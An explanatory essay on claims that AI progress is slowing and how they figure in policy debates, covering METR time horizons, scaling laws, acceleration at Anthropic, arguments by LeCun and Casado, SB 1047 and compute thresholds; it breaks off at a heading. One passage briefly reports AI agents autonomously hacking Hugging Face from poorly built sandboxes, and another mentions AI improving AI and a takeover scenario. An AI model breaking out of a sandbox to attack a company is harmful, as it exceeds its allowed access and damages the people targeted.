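# Claims that AI progress is slowing, and how they are used in AI policy debates

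## What a slowdown claim says

A slowdown claim is a statement that AI capabilities are improving more slowly than before, have stopped improving, or remain far from some dangerous level. Since 2023, people on several sides of AI policy debates have used such claims, often to support opposite conclusions. An essayist in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that progress is slowing and that regulation is therefore the greater risk. The Center for AI Policy, in *Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI* (2024), urges Congress to pass safety legislation now, arguing that even slower progress would leave little time to prepare.

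### Five claims under one name

Talk of a slowdown runs together at least five statements:

- Current AI systems are weak.
- The rate at which they improve is falling.
- One method of improving them, larger pre-training, yields less than it did.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, is not near. Definitions of AGI differ.
- AI has a permanent ceiling.

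Slowdown claims can concern a level, a rate, the return on one technique, a distance or a limit, and none of these claims implies another. Applying the same measure to each helps to show this. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, times human experts on software tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's 50% time horizon. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes.

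Suppose a model starts at those 4 minutes and its horizon doubles every month, because each larger training run improves it as much as the last. The model is weak, but the other four claims can all be false. After eleven or twelve doublings, or about a year, it could do tasks that fill a working month. Now suppose a model can already do month-long tasks, and its doubling time rises from four months to eight because its developer is adding computing power more slowly. The rate of improvement has fallen, yet AGI may be only a doubling or two away. Some people do expect both a slowdown and AGI soon. *METR Time Horizons* gives a forecast, written after METR updated its estimates for 2026, in which horizons are growing about tenfold a year, growth slows from 2026 or 2027, and the median time to AGI is still three years.

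Inferring one of the five claims from another requires an extra premise, which usually goes unstated in policy arguments. Larger pre-training can yield less than expected while some other kind of training more than makes up for it. AGI can be thirty years off even though models excel at programming and improve steadily everywhere, if they started far enough behind in the rest of intellectual work. Physics presumably sets a permanent ceiling for any computer, but if that ceiling is far above human ability, it has no bearing on whether AI today is strong, accelerating or close to AGI.

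### Larger pre-training and the reports of November 2024

Scaling means improving models by using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. Booth (2024), in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*, traces the industry's confidence in scaling up pre-training to 2017 research at the Chinese firm Baidu, which found that more data and computing power brought mathematically predictable gains. OpenAI named this pattern "scaling laws" in 2020.

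A scaling law usually gives a model's prediction error as L = L₀ + A·C^(−α), where C is the computing power used in training, L₀ is the error that no amount of computing removes, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from earlier runs. If α is 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the removable part of the error by about 11 percent, and the next tenfold increase cuts what remains by another 11 percent. Diminishing returns are therefore part of the law, but a training run with a higher error than the formula predicts would count against it.

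In the first half of November 2024, several news organisations reported disappointment with the largest new models. Booth recounts that The Information described doubts inside OpenAI after an unreleased model, Orion, fell short of expectations in internal tests. Reuters and Bloomberg then reported diminishing returns at leading companies. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said that gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Gary Marcus, a writer on AI who had been warning of a wall since 2022, thought the field was stuck. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, replied that it had seen no deviation from scaling laws, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "there is no wall."

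The reports did not settle even the narrow claim about pre-training. The Center for AI Policy pointed out that the companies had not disclosed how much more data, electricity and hardware went into the disappointing models, so outsiders could not tell whether the results fit the curve. No one had the hardware to repeat the earlier jumps in computing power, either. Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research nonprofit Epoch AI, told Booth that GPT-4 had taken about 100 times the computing power of GPT-3. Another step of that size would need up to a million specialised chips (GPUs), and the largest single installation then known had 100,000.

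Developers meanwhile found other uses for computing power. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, describes two. The first is post-training, which refines a pre-trained model, increasingly by rewarding it for good answers (reinforcement learning). The second is runtime compute, which a model uses to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in preview two months before the press reports, was the first prominent model to do this. Longer reasoning yields more correct answers, which developers can feed back into training.

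Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the best statistical account of what followed. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. Two straight lines described it best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI adds that the three accelerating measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. So the November reports may have been right about pre-training, but the wider conclusion that AI progress was slowing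 turned out to be wrong, at least in those two fields.

### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4. The name led people to expect another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They got a system of two models, as the Center for AI Safety explained in *AI Safety Newsletter #61*. One is an improved version of GPT-4o that answers quickly, and the other reasons step by step, like OpenAI's earlier o3. *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported that GPT-5 roughly matched o3 on several coding tests and clearly trailed xAI's Grok 4 on a test of abstract puzzles.

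Many observers took this for a plateau, a period in which capabilities improve little or not at all. White House advisers soon cited the launch as evidence against a takeoff, a rapid rise in capability driven by AI systems improving AI. Newport made the fullest technical case for a plateau in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He argued that pre-training had produced the large gains of GPT-3 and GPT-4 and then faltered, and that post-training could only refine existing models, which raised scores on particular benchmarks without the broad gains of earlier years.

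The launch of GPT-5 was a very weak test of larger pre-training, though. Rohan Pandey, who had worked on GPT-5, said that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had multiplied pre-training compute by about 100 but that the step to GPT-5 had not, according to Transformer. Contrary to the headlines, the launch suggested that progress was not slowing. GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes was a record, and METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called the model "somewhat above-trend."

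Much of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from comparing it with o3, which was less than four months old. GPT-5 was a small advance over o3, but the Center for AI Safety judged it a step change from GPT-4 as it stood in 2023. When a company releases improvements every few months, a launch will rarely look dramatic next to the previous one.

Models improved fairly quickly after Newport's title raised the possibility that they wouldn't. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's estimates rose from 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling twice in the six months between the last two models. (GPT-5's figure is higher here because METR had switched to a larger set of tasks.) Newport's narrower point, that post-training brings more specialised gains, has held up better, since it agrees with Epoch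 AI's caution about programming and mathematics.

### Exponential or sigmoid

The most careful academic version of the slowdown claim concerns the shape of METR's curve. METR found in March 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that the same kind of data support a plateau equally well. Their argument appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as a position paper with a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

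METR estimates each model's horizon h from the model's successes and failures, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of h against the release date d, log h = β₀ + β₁d. On this fit, h grows exponentially. Ge and colleagues used METR's 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, but fitted a sigmoid instead: h = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂), where σ(x) = eˣ/(1+eˣ). This S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, is steepest at its inflection point, and then flattens towards the ceiling γ. Their fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

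METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the time horizon, h, so mistaking 2 minutes for 4 counts as much as mistaking 2 hours for 4. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in h itself, which gives the newest models, with the longest horizons, most of the influence on the fit. Their sigmoid has a far smaller error on that scale than METR's exponential (27 against 340), but they concede that the comparison is unfair because the two methods minimise different errors. METR objects to any sigmoid fit because the early part of a sigmoid is nearly indistinguishable from an exponential, so small changes in early data can move the estimated ceiling enormously.

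The simple sigmoid soon proved wrong. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, and this one's inflection point fell two months before the release of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If the curve fits the data closely, its ceiling must therefore be below about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in the month the preprint appeared, and the effect of METR's change of tasks is much too small to explain the gap. The opposing forecast, an exponential that doubles every seven months, was also too low. Starting from GPT-5's revised 3 hours, it gives between five and six hours for February 2026, less than half of what METR measured.

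Ge and colleagues also offered a second model, which is harder to dismiss. It treats an AI model's horizon as the product of two sigmoids, one for base capability and one for reasoning. Base capability passes its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. The first inflection is the claim about pre-training in mathematical form. Ge and colleagues prove, for a simplified version, that a product of staggered sigmoids keeps growing rapidly until the last one bends, and then flattens. Under this view, progress continues for as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving. The second model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then turns flat.

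No one can check that turn on METR's own scale. The public series ends in May 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and when METR added that model, it warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) had cautioned in March that results were growing more sensitive to analysis choices as fewer tasks remained that models could not complete. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

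In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This gives little support to a slowdown claim, because it mostly lowers estimates of the progress made in 2023 and 2024, when the leading models were crossing that range. Nguyen and Fithian explicitly do not challenge the exponential growth that METR observed.

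### Acceleration at Anthropic

The strongest evidence about the second half of 2026 comes from inside a single company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A small team reached this conclusion after spending eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and holding about fifteen interviews with its staff.

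The public part of the calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable analytical choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI itself. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), and it found no bottleneck about to stop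 the trend.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require researchers' labour to speed up roughly tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because ideas also get harder to find. The estimate relies on a very simple model of research, though Anthropic staff informally report a similar speed-up of about twelve times.

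Outsiders can verify little of this. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also acknowledged that the speed-up may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not extend to messier work. However, its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its expectations for future models more than its observations of current ones.

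*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone could be explained by one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that the unreleased models rule out this explanation. Someone who follows only product launches may therefore sincerely report a steadier pace than the developers see.

At the end of 2026, there is very little evidence that the rate of improvement is falling in programming and mathematics. For work that no program can grade, there is little evidence either way. The acceleration does not show whether larger pre-training runs yield less than they used to, because it reflects the combined effect of every source of progress. Trend lines also cannot rule out a plateau that has not yet begun.

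### Strategic use

A speaker uses a claim strategically when they choose it for its effect on a decision. The claim may be true or false, and the speaker may or may not believe it. A defence lawyer who opens with a client's genuine alibi, for example, is being both strategic and honest.

A speaker's interest in a claim does not prove that the claim is false or that the speaker used it strategically. Sutskever's new company had less money and computing power than its rivals, and Booth observed that a breakdown in scaling would help to reduce that disadvantage. The Center for AI Policy found the claim about pre-training hard to believe for that reason. But Sutskever had also said that the task was now to scale the right thing, and the success of reasoning models supports that view. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had the opposite interest and predicted that scaling would continue,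 but his interest did not make the prediction false. Showing that a claim was used strategically requires evidence of the choice itself, such as a private message, or a speaker whose account of the pace of progress changes with the policy at stake.

Speakers face such choices in many decisions about AI, because the rules themselves are based on assumptions about the pace of progress. For example, the Biden administration set the reporting threshold in its 2023 executive order above the largest models of the day, expecting later ones to cross it. By July 2026, some of the pressure for a slower pace came from within the industry, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

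| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | An open letter after GPT-4's release calls for a six-month pause in training larger systems | Booth |
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order requires developers to report on models above a compute threshold, a legal line counted in training operations | Booth |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force, with a compute threshold for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | CFG |
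| September 2024 | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes the AI safety bill SB 1047 | City Journal |
| July 2025 | A proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws fails in Congress | Transformer |
| August 2025 | Nvidia starts shipping its H20 AI chips to China after the US government approves the sales | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | More than 1,200 AI company workers ask Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI down | Nolan |
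| September 2026 | Amodei calls on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models | Chan and Huamani |

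## The argument that AI is too weak to need rules yet

A common argument against new AI rules is that AI cannot yet do anything that would justify them. The argument rests on a claim about the present level of capability, so it can be sound even while AI improves quickly. In full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. No AI system has the dangerous capability that worries supporters of the rules.
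2. No such system is close.
3. Legislators who write rules before the capability exists will aim them badly, because they do not know what form it will take.
4. The rules would cost something now.
5. Governments should therefore wait.

The conclusion also depends on the rarely stated assumption that governments will still be able to act in time once the danger becomes visible.

The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, asked California's governor to veto a bill that would have made developers test their largest models for the ability to cause catastrophes. It called mass-casualty harms "theoretical", because no one had yet used an AI model to cause one, and called the bill's damage to California's economy "all too real".

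### LeCun on jets and cats

Yann LeCun gave the best-known version of the argument in 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computer science, for work on neural networks. He told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, according to TechSpot. In an interview with the Financial Times on 19 October 2023, he said that regulating AI now would be like regulating jet airlines in the mid-1920s, some 15 years before the first jet flew, CoinGeek reported. He added that the debate on existential risk was premature until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat.

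LeCun gave technical reasons. In remarks that appear in Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us*, he said AI models did not understand how the world works and could not plan or really reason. A 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and no car could do the same. He thought human-like AI would take several "conceptual breakthroughs", though The Decoder noted that he had no doubt machines would eventually surpass people in most areas. This was an argument about timing, but he also had an objection that would apply however strong AI became. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*, he accused supporters of regulation of seeking "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors.

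The history of aviation only partly supports LeCun's comparison. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the federal government began to license pilots and certify aircraft. Legislators dealt with the propeller planes of the day and did not try to write rules for jets, which is roughly what he recommends. But because the United States had started early, it already had about 25 years of experience certifying aircraft and investigating crashes when jet airliners arrived in the 1950s.

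LeCun's cat test is a worse guide to a system's danger, because it measures how efficiently the system learns, and the danger depends on what the system can do. A model that learns far less efficiently than a cat can still find security holes in software, because its developer has trained it on more code than any person could read. The test is relevant to one scenario, in which an AI outwits humanity and takes over, but it has little bearing on what people might do with a merely useful model.

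LeCun objected to regulating AI research and development but accepted rules for products. He told Wired that companies using AI in industries such as pharmaceuticals would have to follow those industries' existing rules, according to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*.

By 2026 LeCun had left Meta and started AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems that predict how the physical world will respond to an action. He now calls language models a dead end, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He has had a commercial interest in both jobs, since rules on large models would have applied to Meta, and AMI is selling an alternative to language models. Because he kept his view after leaving Meta, it probably isn't just a product of Meta's interests.

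LeCun still opposes most regulation of AI development. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes his speech at the UN's Open Source Week, in which he said that the dangers of cyberattacks and bioweapon recipes were "very widely overstated" and compared limits on access to AI with limits on the printing press. Much of his case does not depend on AI being weak, because he argued that a few companies controlling everyone's information would threaten democracy and cultural diversity. He conceded that language models were smart in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but said that human-level AI would take much longer than two or three years.

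On 12 October 2026, at an event in Seoul, LeCun rejected calls to slow AI development. According to a Korean news report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said that AI was not smart enough to control humanity and that, given proper safety standards, developing it was safer than building jets. In 2023 he had compared AI to jets before they existed, but now he used jets as an example of something engineers know how to make safe. Standards can be voluntary, so he was not endorsing legislation, but he was accepting that there is already something to make safe.

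### Casado on rare cases

Martin Casado is a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested heavily in AI companies. In 2024 he debated the subject at length with Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The transcript, *AI Safety Regulations*, contains a more developed argument than LeCun's.

Casado says that AI has improved steadily for about 80 years, and that at each advance people have thought general intelligence was near. Each time, he says, what looked like exponential growth was the early part of a sigmoid.

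Casado thinks the curves flatten because the world is "heavy-tailed". Common queries make up most Google searches, but most distinct queries are rare. A system can therefore handle most of its workload and still fail at most kinds of task. His example is a chatbot that answers 90 percent of a company's IT help requests. If 85 of every 100 requests are password resets, the chatbot has dealt with only five of the other fifteen. In his view, language models reproduce the patterns in human writing, so they do well on routine work and badly on anything new.

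Casado's main historical example is self-driving cars. Sebastian Thrun's team at Stanford won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a US government race for driverless vehicles, and many people assumed that robotaxis would soon follow. (Casado remembers the race as 1,200 miles in 2003 or 2004, but it was about 132 miles and took place in 2005.) Two decades and nearly $100 billion later, he said, a driverless ride was still about three times worse than Uber on cost. He expected AI agents to follow the same path, and companies to redesign websites to suit them, much as strawberry growers plant in neat rows to suit machines.

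Casado sees no evidence that AI differs in kind from other software, which governments have regulated for decades. In the early days of the internet, worms disabled computers in hospitals, and the countries that relied most on networks became the most vulnerable. Policymakers still left the underlying technology open and regulated its uses. Casado would do the same for AI, prosecuting criminals who misuse a model and holding its developer liable only if the developer had trained it for malicious purposes. When Labenz asked about companies that sell agents that phone people on their own, Casado agreed that it was fair to require them to refuse egregiously criminal requests, but insisted that general-purpose models should be treated differently.

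Labenz gave a good reply to the sigmoid argument, pointing out that the curve may flatten well above human ability, so its shape is not reassuring unless Casado can say where it will flatten.

Heavy tails are also much more of a problem for businesses than for criminals. A robotaxi has to handle every junction it meets, including unusual ones, but a hacker needs only one flaw in one system, can try thousands of times, and loses little when most attempts fail. A model may therefore be too unreliable to do a job well and still be a serious danger. Casado's argument is mostly about whether models will do jobs well.

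Self-driving cars have also improved a lot since the interview. In 2025 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, passed several hundred thousand paid rides a week, and it reports in its published safety analyses that its cars have fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A rival, Cruise, had done worse. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

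The Cruise crash supports Casado's point that rare situations are the hardest part. But Waymo's cars now carry passengers on a large scale. California could act against Cruise because it already had rules. Its first law on self-driving cars regulates a use of AI, as Casado recommends, and the state passed it in 2012, years before any company there carried paying passengers without a driver. None of this shows whether a driverless ride is now cheaper to provide than an Uber, which was his other point.

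One thing Casado said would change his mind was a model that could simulate chaotic physical systems, such as two fluids mixing, further than conventional programs can. LeCun describes something close to this in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). Researchers train a neural network on a small simulated cube of the universe, then use it to make coarse predictions at scales where solving the full equations is infeasible. This is useful for science but has no obvious connection with danger, so Casado may have picked the wrong test. He also wanted evidence that computers could improve themselves. METR's finding that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is at least some evidence of this, though people still direct that research.

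### Marginal risk

That December, Casado turned his view into a test for legislation in an essay for Fortune, *a16z partner Martin Casado* (2024). He wrote that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's "marginal risk". He defined this as a new class of risk, introduced by a new technology, that requires a fundamental shift in policy. He argued that internet worms had posed such a risk but that AI so far had not. He found the record reassuring because many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with minimal effects on security threats. He also said there was no meaningful example of deepfakes skewing the 2024 US presidential election.

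In the same essay, Casado cited cars that "drive safer than humans" as proof of AI's benefits. In the interview a few months earlier, he had used self-driving cars to show AI's limits. The two statements are compatible, because his earlier complaint was mainly about cost and rare cases.

Researchers usually define marginal risk more broadly than Casado does. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) defines it as the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing technology, such as a search engine. A model that makes a known kind of attack 20 percent more likely to succeed adds marginal risk by this definition, possibly a lot, but it may add none by Casado's because the attack is not a new class of risk.

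Kapoor and colleagues also found that, for several kinds of misuse, there was too little research to tell how large the marginal risk was. Casado takes gaps like these as a reason not to change the rules, but they are just as good a reason to require more testing. His test also gives companies that would prefer no regulation a reason not to measure the risk, if measuring it is voluntary and regulation has to wait until someone has done so.

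### Lofgren's objection and Wiener's reply

Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose, opposed the Californian bill SB 1047 for a reason that sounds similar to LeCun's. In a letter to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, on 7 August 2024, she called its requirements premature because the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that developers had no standardised evaluation they could use to determine with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm, and that the bill relied on guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not yet produced.

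Lofgren's objection is about safety science, so it can hold even for a very powerful model. LeCun would wait for a capability to exist, whereas Lofgren would wait for a reliable way to measure it. If AI became dangerous next year while evaluations stayed crude, only Lofgren's objection would still apply. Governments can shorten her wait, unlike LeCun's, by paying for better evaluations. She asked California to set the bill aside for further study, but she supported its plan for a public computing cluster and its protections for whistleblowers.

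Lofgren did borrow from the other argument, writing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties and that the bill neglected harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. In a statement reported by CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, a group of academic researchers went further and objected to the "unscientific nature" of AI risk forecasting and capability assessment. If they were right, waiting for evaluations to mature might be pointless.

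Wiener (2024) replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He argued that standards were more developed than Lofgren suggested, since NIST had just issued a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful models and the largest developers had already promised in Seoul to carry out safety testing. The bill referred to NIST guidance and industry practice so that its requirements could change as the science did. He wrote that legislators would never pass anything if they insisted on waiting until standards were completely clear.

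Wiener also disputed that the risks were hypothetical. OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified chemical, biological and nuclear misuse as a potential threat from their models. One expert who had tested a model intensively said that such tools had gone from terrible to "quite good" in a year. Bengio and Hinton supported Wiener. On the day of Lofgren's letter, they signed the *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), which called the bill the "bare minimum" for regulating the next generation of AI.

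Wiener had the better argument about waiting, since "further study" has no natural end, but Lofgren was more convincing about what a test proves. If a developer must certify a model as safe and the available tests are poor, a pass may give false reassurance. But evaluators improve with practice, and a duty to test models and publish the methods would give them the practice that Lofgren said they lacked.

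Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Lofgren welcomed the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), saying that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data and come from the federal government. Wiener had already pointed out that Congress had passed no major technology law since the days of floppy disks, apart from the ban on TikTok. That record also complicates Casado's internet precedent. Policymakers did leave the internet open and wait for problems, but when problems emerged in privacy and on social media, Congress mostly failed to act.

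### How the premises look at the end of 2026

At least one dangerous capability is no longer hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what they were asked to do, inside sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents were "totally preventable". He may well be right, but that makes the incident a better argument for rules than against them. Governments write building codes and aviation standards because many fires and crashes are preventable. The incident still fell far short of the mass casualties that worried Wiener, and it does not refute NetChoice's narrower statement about such casualties.

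The claim that danger is not close has become less convincing in some fields. In 2023 LeCun said that AI systems could not really reason, but by 2026 he was making an exception for mathematics and coding. The exception matters because breaking into computers is largely coding. He still has a strong case about the physical world. He told Manyika that AI does not come close to animals in understanding it. A danger that required skilled robots would probably be further away.

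The premise that early rules miss their target has better evidence behind it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended use and had no specific regime for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and legislators had to add one. Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring developers to test what their models can do, because such a rule doesn't depend on predicting the results. If LeCun is right and the models are weak, the tests will find nothing dangerous and the developer will have spent some money unnecessarily.

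The remaining question is how much money the rules would cost. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that SB 1047 would hinder innovation and investment. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, feared that developers would stop sharing models openly because they could not foresee every misuse, which would hurt universities in particular. Lofgren gave a real example, Meta's decision not to release advanced multimodal models in Europe because of rules there. Wiener answered that his bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and that companies had also threatened to leave California over its privacy law. The burden was probably real but concentrated on a few very rich companies, though users of their open models might have lost out as well.

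### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can easily change it but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. In the first decade of the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust from untarred roads. People built their towns around cars before they understood what cars did to cities and the air.

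LeCun and Casado emphasise the first half of the dilemma, that a technology's harms are hard to predict early on. A legislator writing AI rules in 2023 might well have worried about the wrong harms. But LeCun and Casado's argument leaves out the second half, that a technology is hard to control once it is widely used. This problem is unusually severe for AI, because once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them and no one can recall them.

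Legislation is also slow. Wiener published the outline of SB 1047 in September 2023. After the veto, California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The process took 28 months, even in a state that was eager to act. The time horizon of the leading models on METR's measure grew 180-fold between the release of GPT-4 and February 2026.

Suppose a government had waited to start work on a law until models could do hour-long tasks. The leading models passed that mark between December 2024 and August 2025. If the government had then taken as long as California did to pass its law and bring it into force, the law would take effect some time in 2027. Anyone who says that danger is not close should therefore say how far away it is, and compare that with the time it takes to pass a law.

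Governments can move faster in an emergency, as Congress did when it passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But legislators write worse laws when they are frightened and in a hurry, so waiting until after a disaster could easily produce worse regulation than passing a modest law early.

### When waiting is the right choice

Waiting can still be reasonable, and a simple calculation helps to show when. Let *c* be the cost of having a rule for one year, *D* the damage that a dangerous system would do, and *p* the probability that a year's delay leaves that damage uncovered by any rule. Let *e* be the share of the damage that the early rule would actually prevent. On these terms, waiting a year is better if

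c > e × p × D.

In an invented example, a rule costs $200 million a year and would prevent half of $100 billion in damage. Waiting is then better only if *p*, the chance of that damage in a given year, is below 0.4 percent, and it is very hard to be that confident about AI. If legislators have misunderstood the problem and the rule would prevent only 1 percent of the damage, waiting is better for any *p* below 20 percent, which is a much easier case to make.

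The best defence of waiting is therefore that early rules would do little good, which matters more than the weakness of today's AI. Collingridge's dilemma applies to laws too, which makes this defence stronger than it first appears. A badly aimed law is hard to repeal once agencies enforce it, lawyers make a living from it and large companies learn to use it against smaller ones. If knowledge is improving quickly, a legislature that waits two years may pass a much better law and keep it for decades.

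Waiting to regulate AI is defensible only if someone is learning about its risks in the meantime. Lofgren cited a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, that recommended leaving open models unrestricted for now while actively monitoring them for risks. This is a coherent way to wait, although monitoring may require developers to disclose information they would rather keep private.

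Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices that would be easy to reverse if they proved wrong, rather than rely on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the dilemma. For example, a legislature can let a reporting requirement expire after three years, but a developer cannot recall a dangerous model's weights after releasing them.

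## The argument that compute thresholds are out of date

A legislature that regulates AI before the danger is obvious has to decide which models its rules cover. Since 2023 the most common answer has been a compute threshold. President Biden's executive order set it at 10²⁶ training operations, the EU AI Act uses 10²⁵, and California's SB 1047 would have used 10²⁶.

Critics say compute thresholds are out of date because a model's training compute no longer indicates how capable or dangerous it is. Most of them think AI is changing too fast for a fixed threshold, but their argument can sound like a claim that progress is slowing, and sometimes it is one.

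### How a compute threshold works

An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Developers estimate the total for a training run with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how the parameters should change. A model with a trillion parameters and about 16.7 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹² × 16.7 × 10¹² operations, or roughly 10²⁶.

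Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. About 10,000 of these chips would need a year to perform 10²⁶ operations, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

A developer chooses the model's size and the amount of training data before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. A company that rents out chips can also check the total compute without seeing the model or its data. No one can test a model's dangerous abilities directly until the model exists.

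### What SB 1047 required

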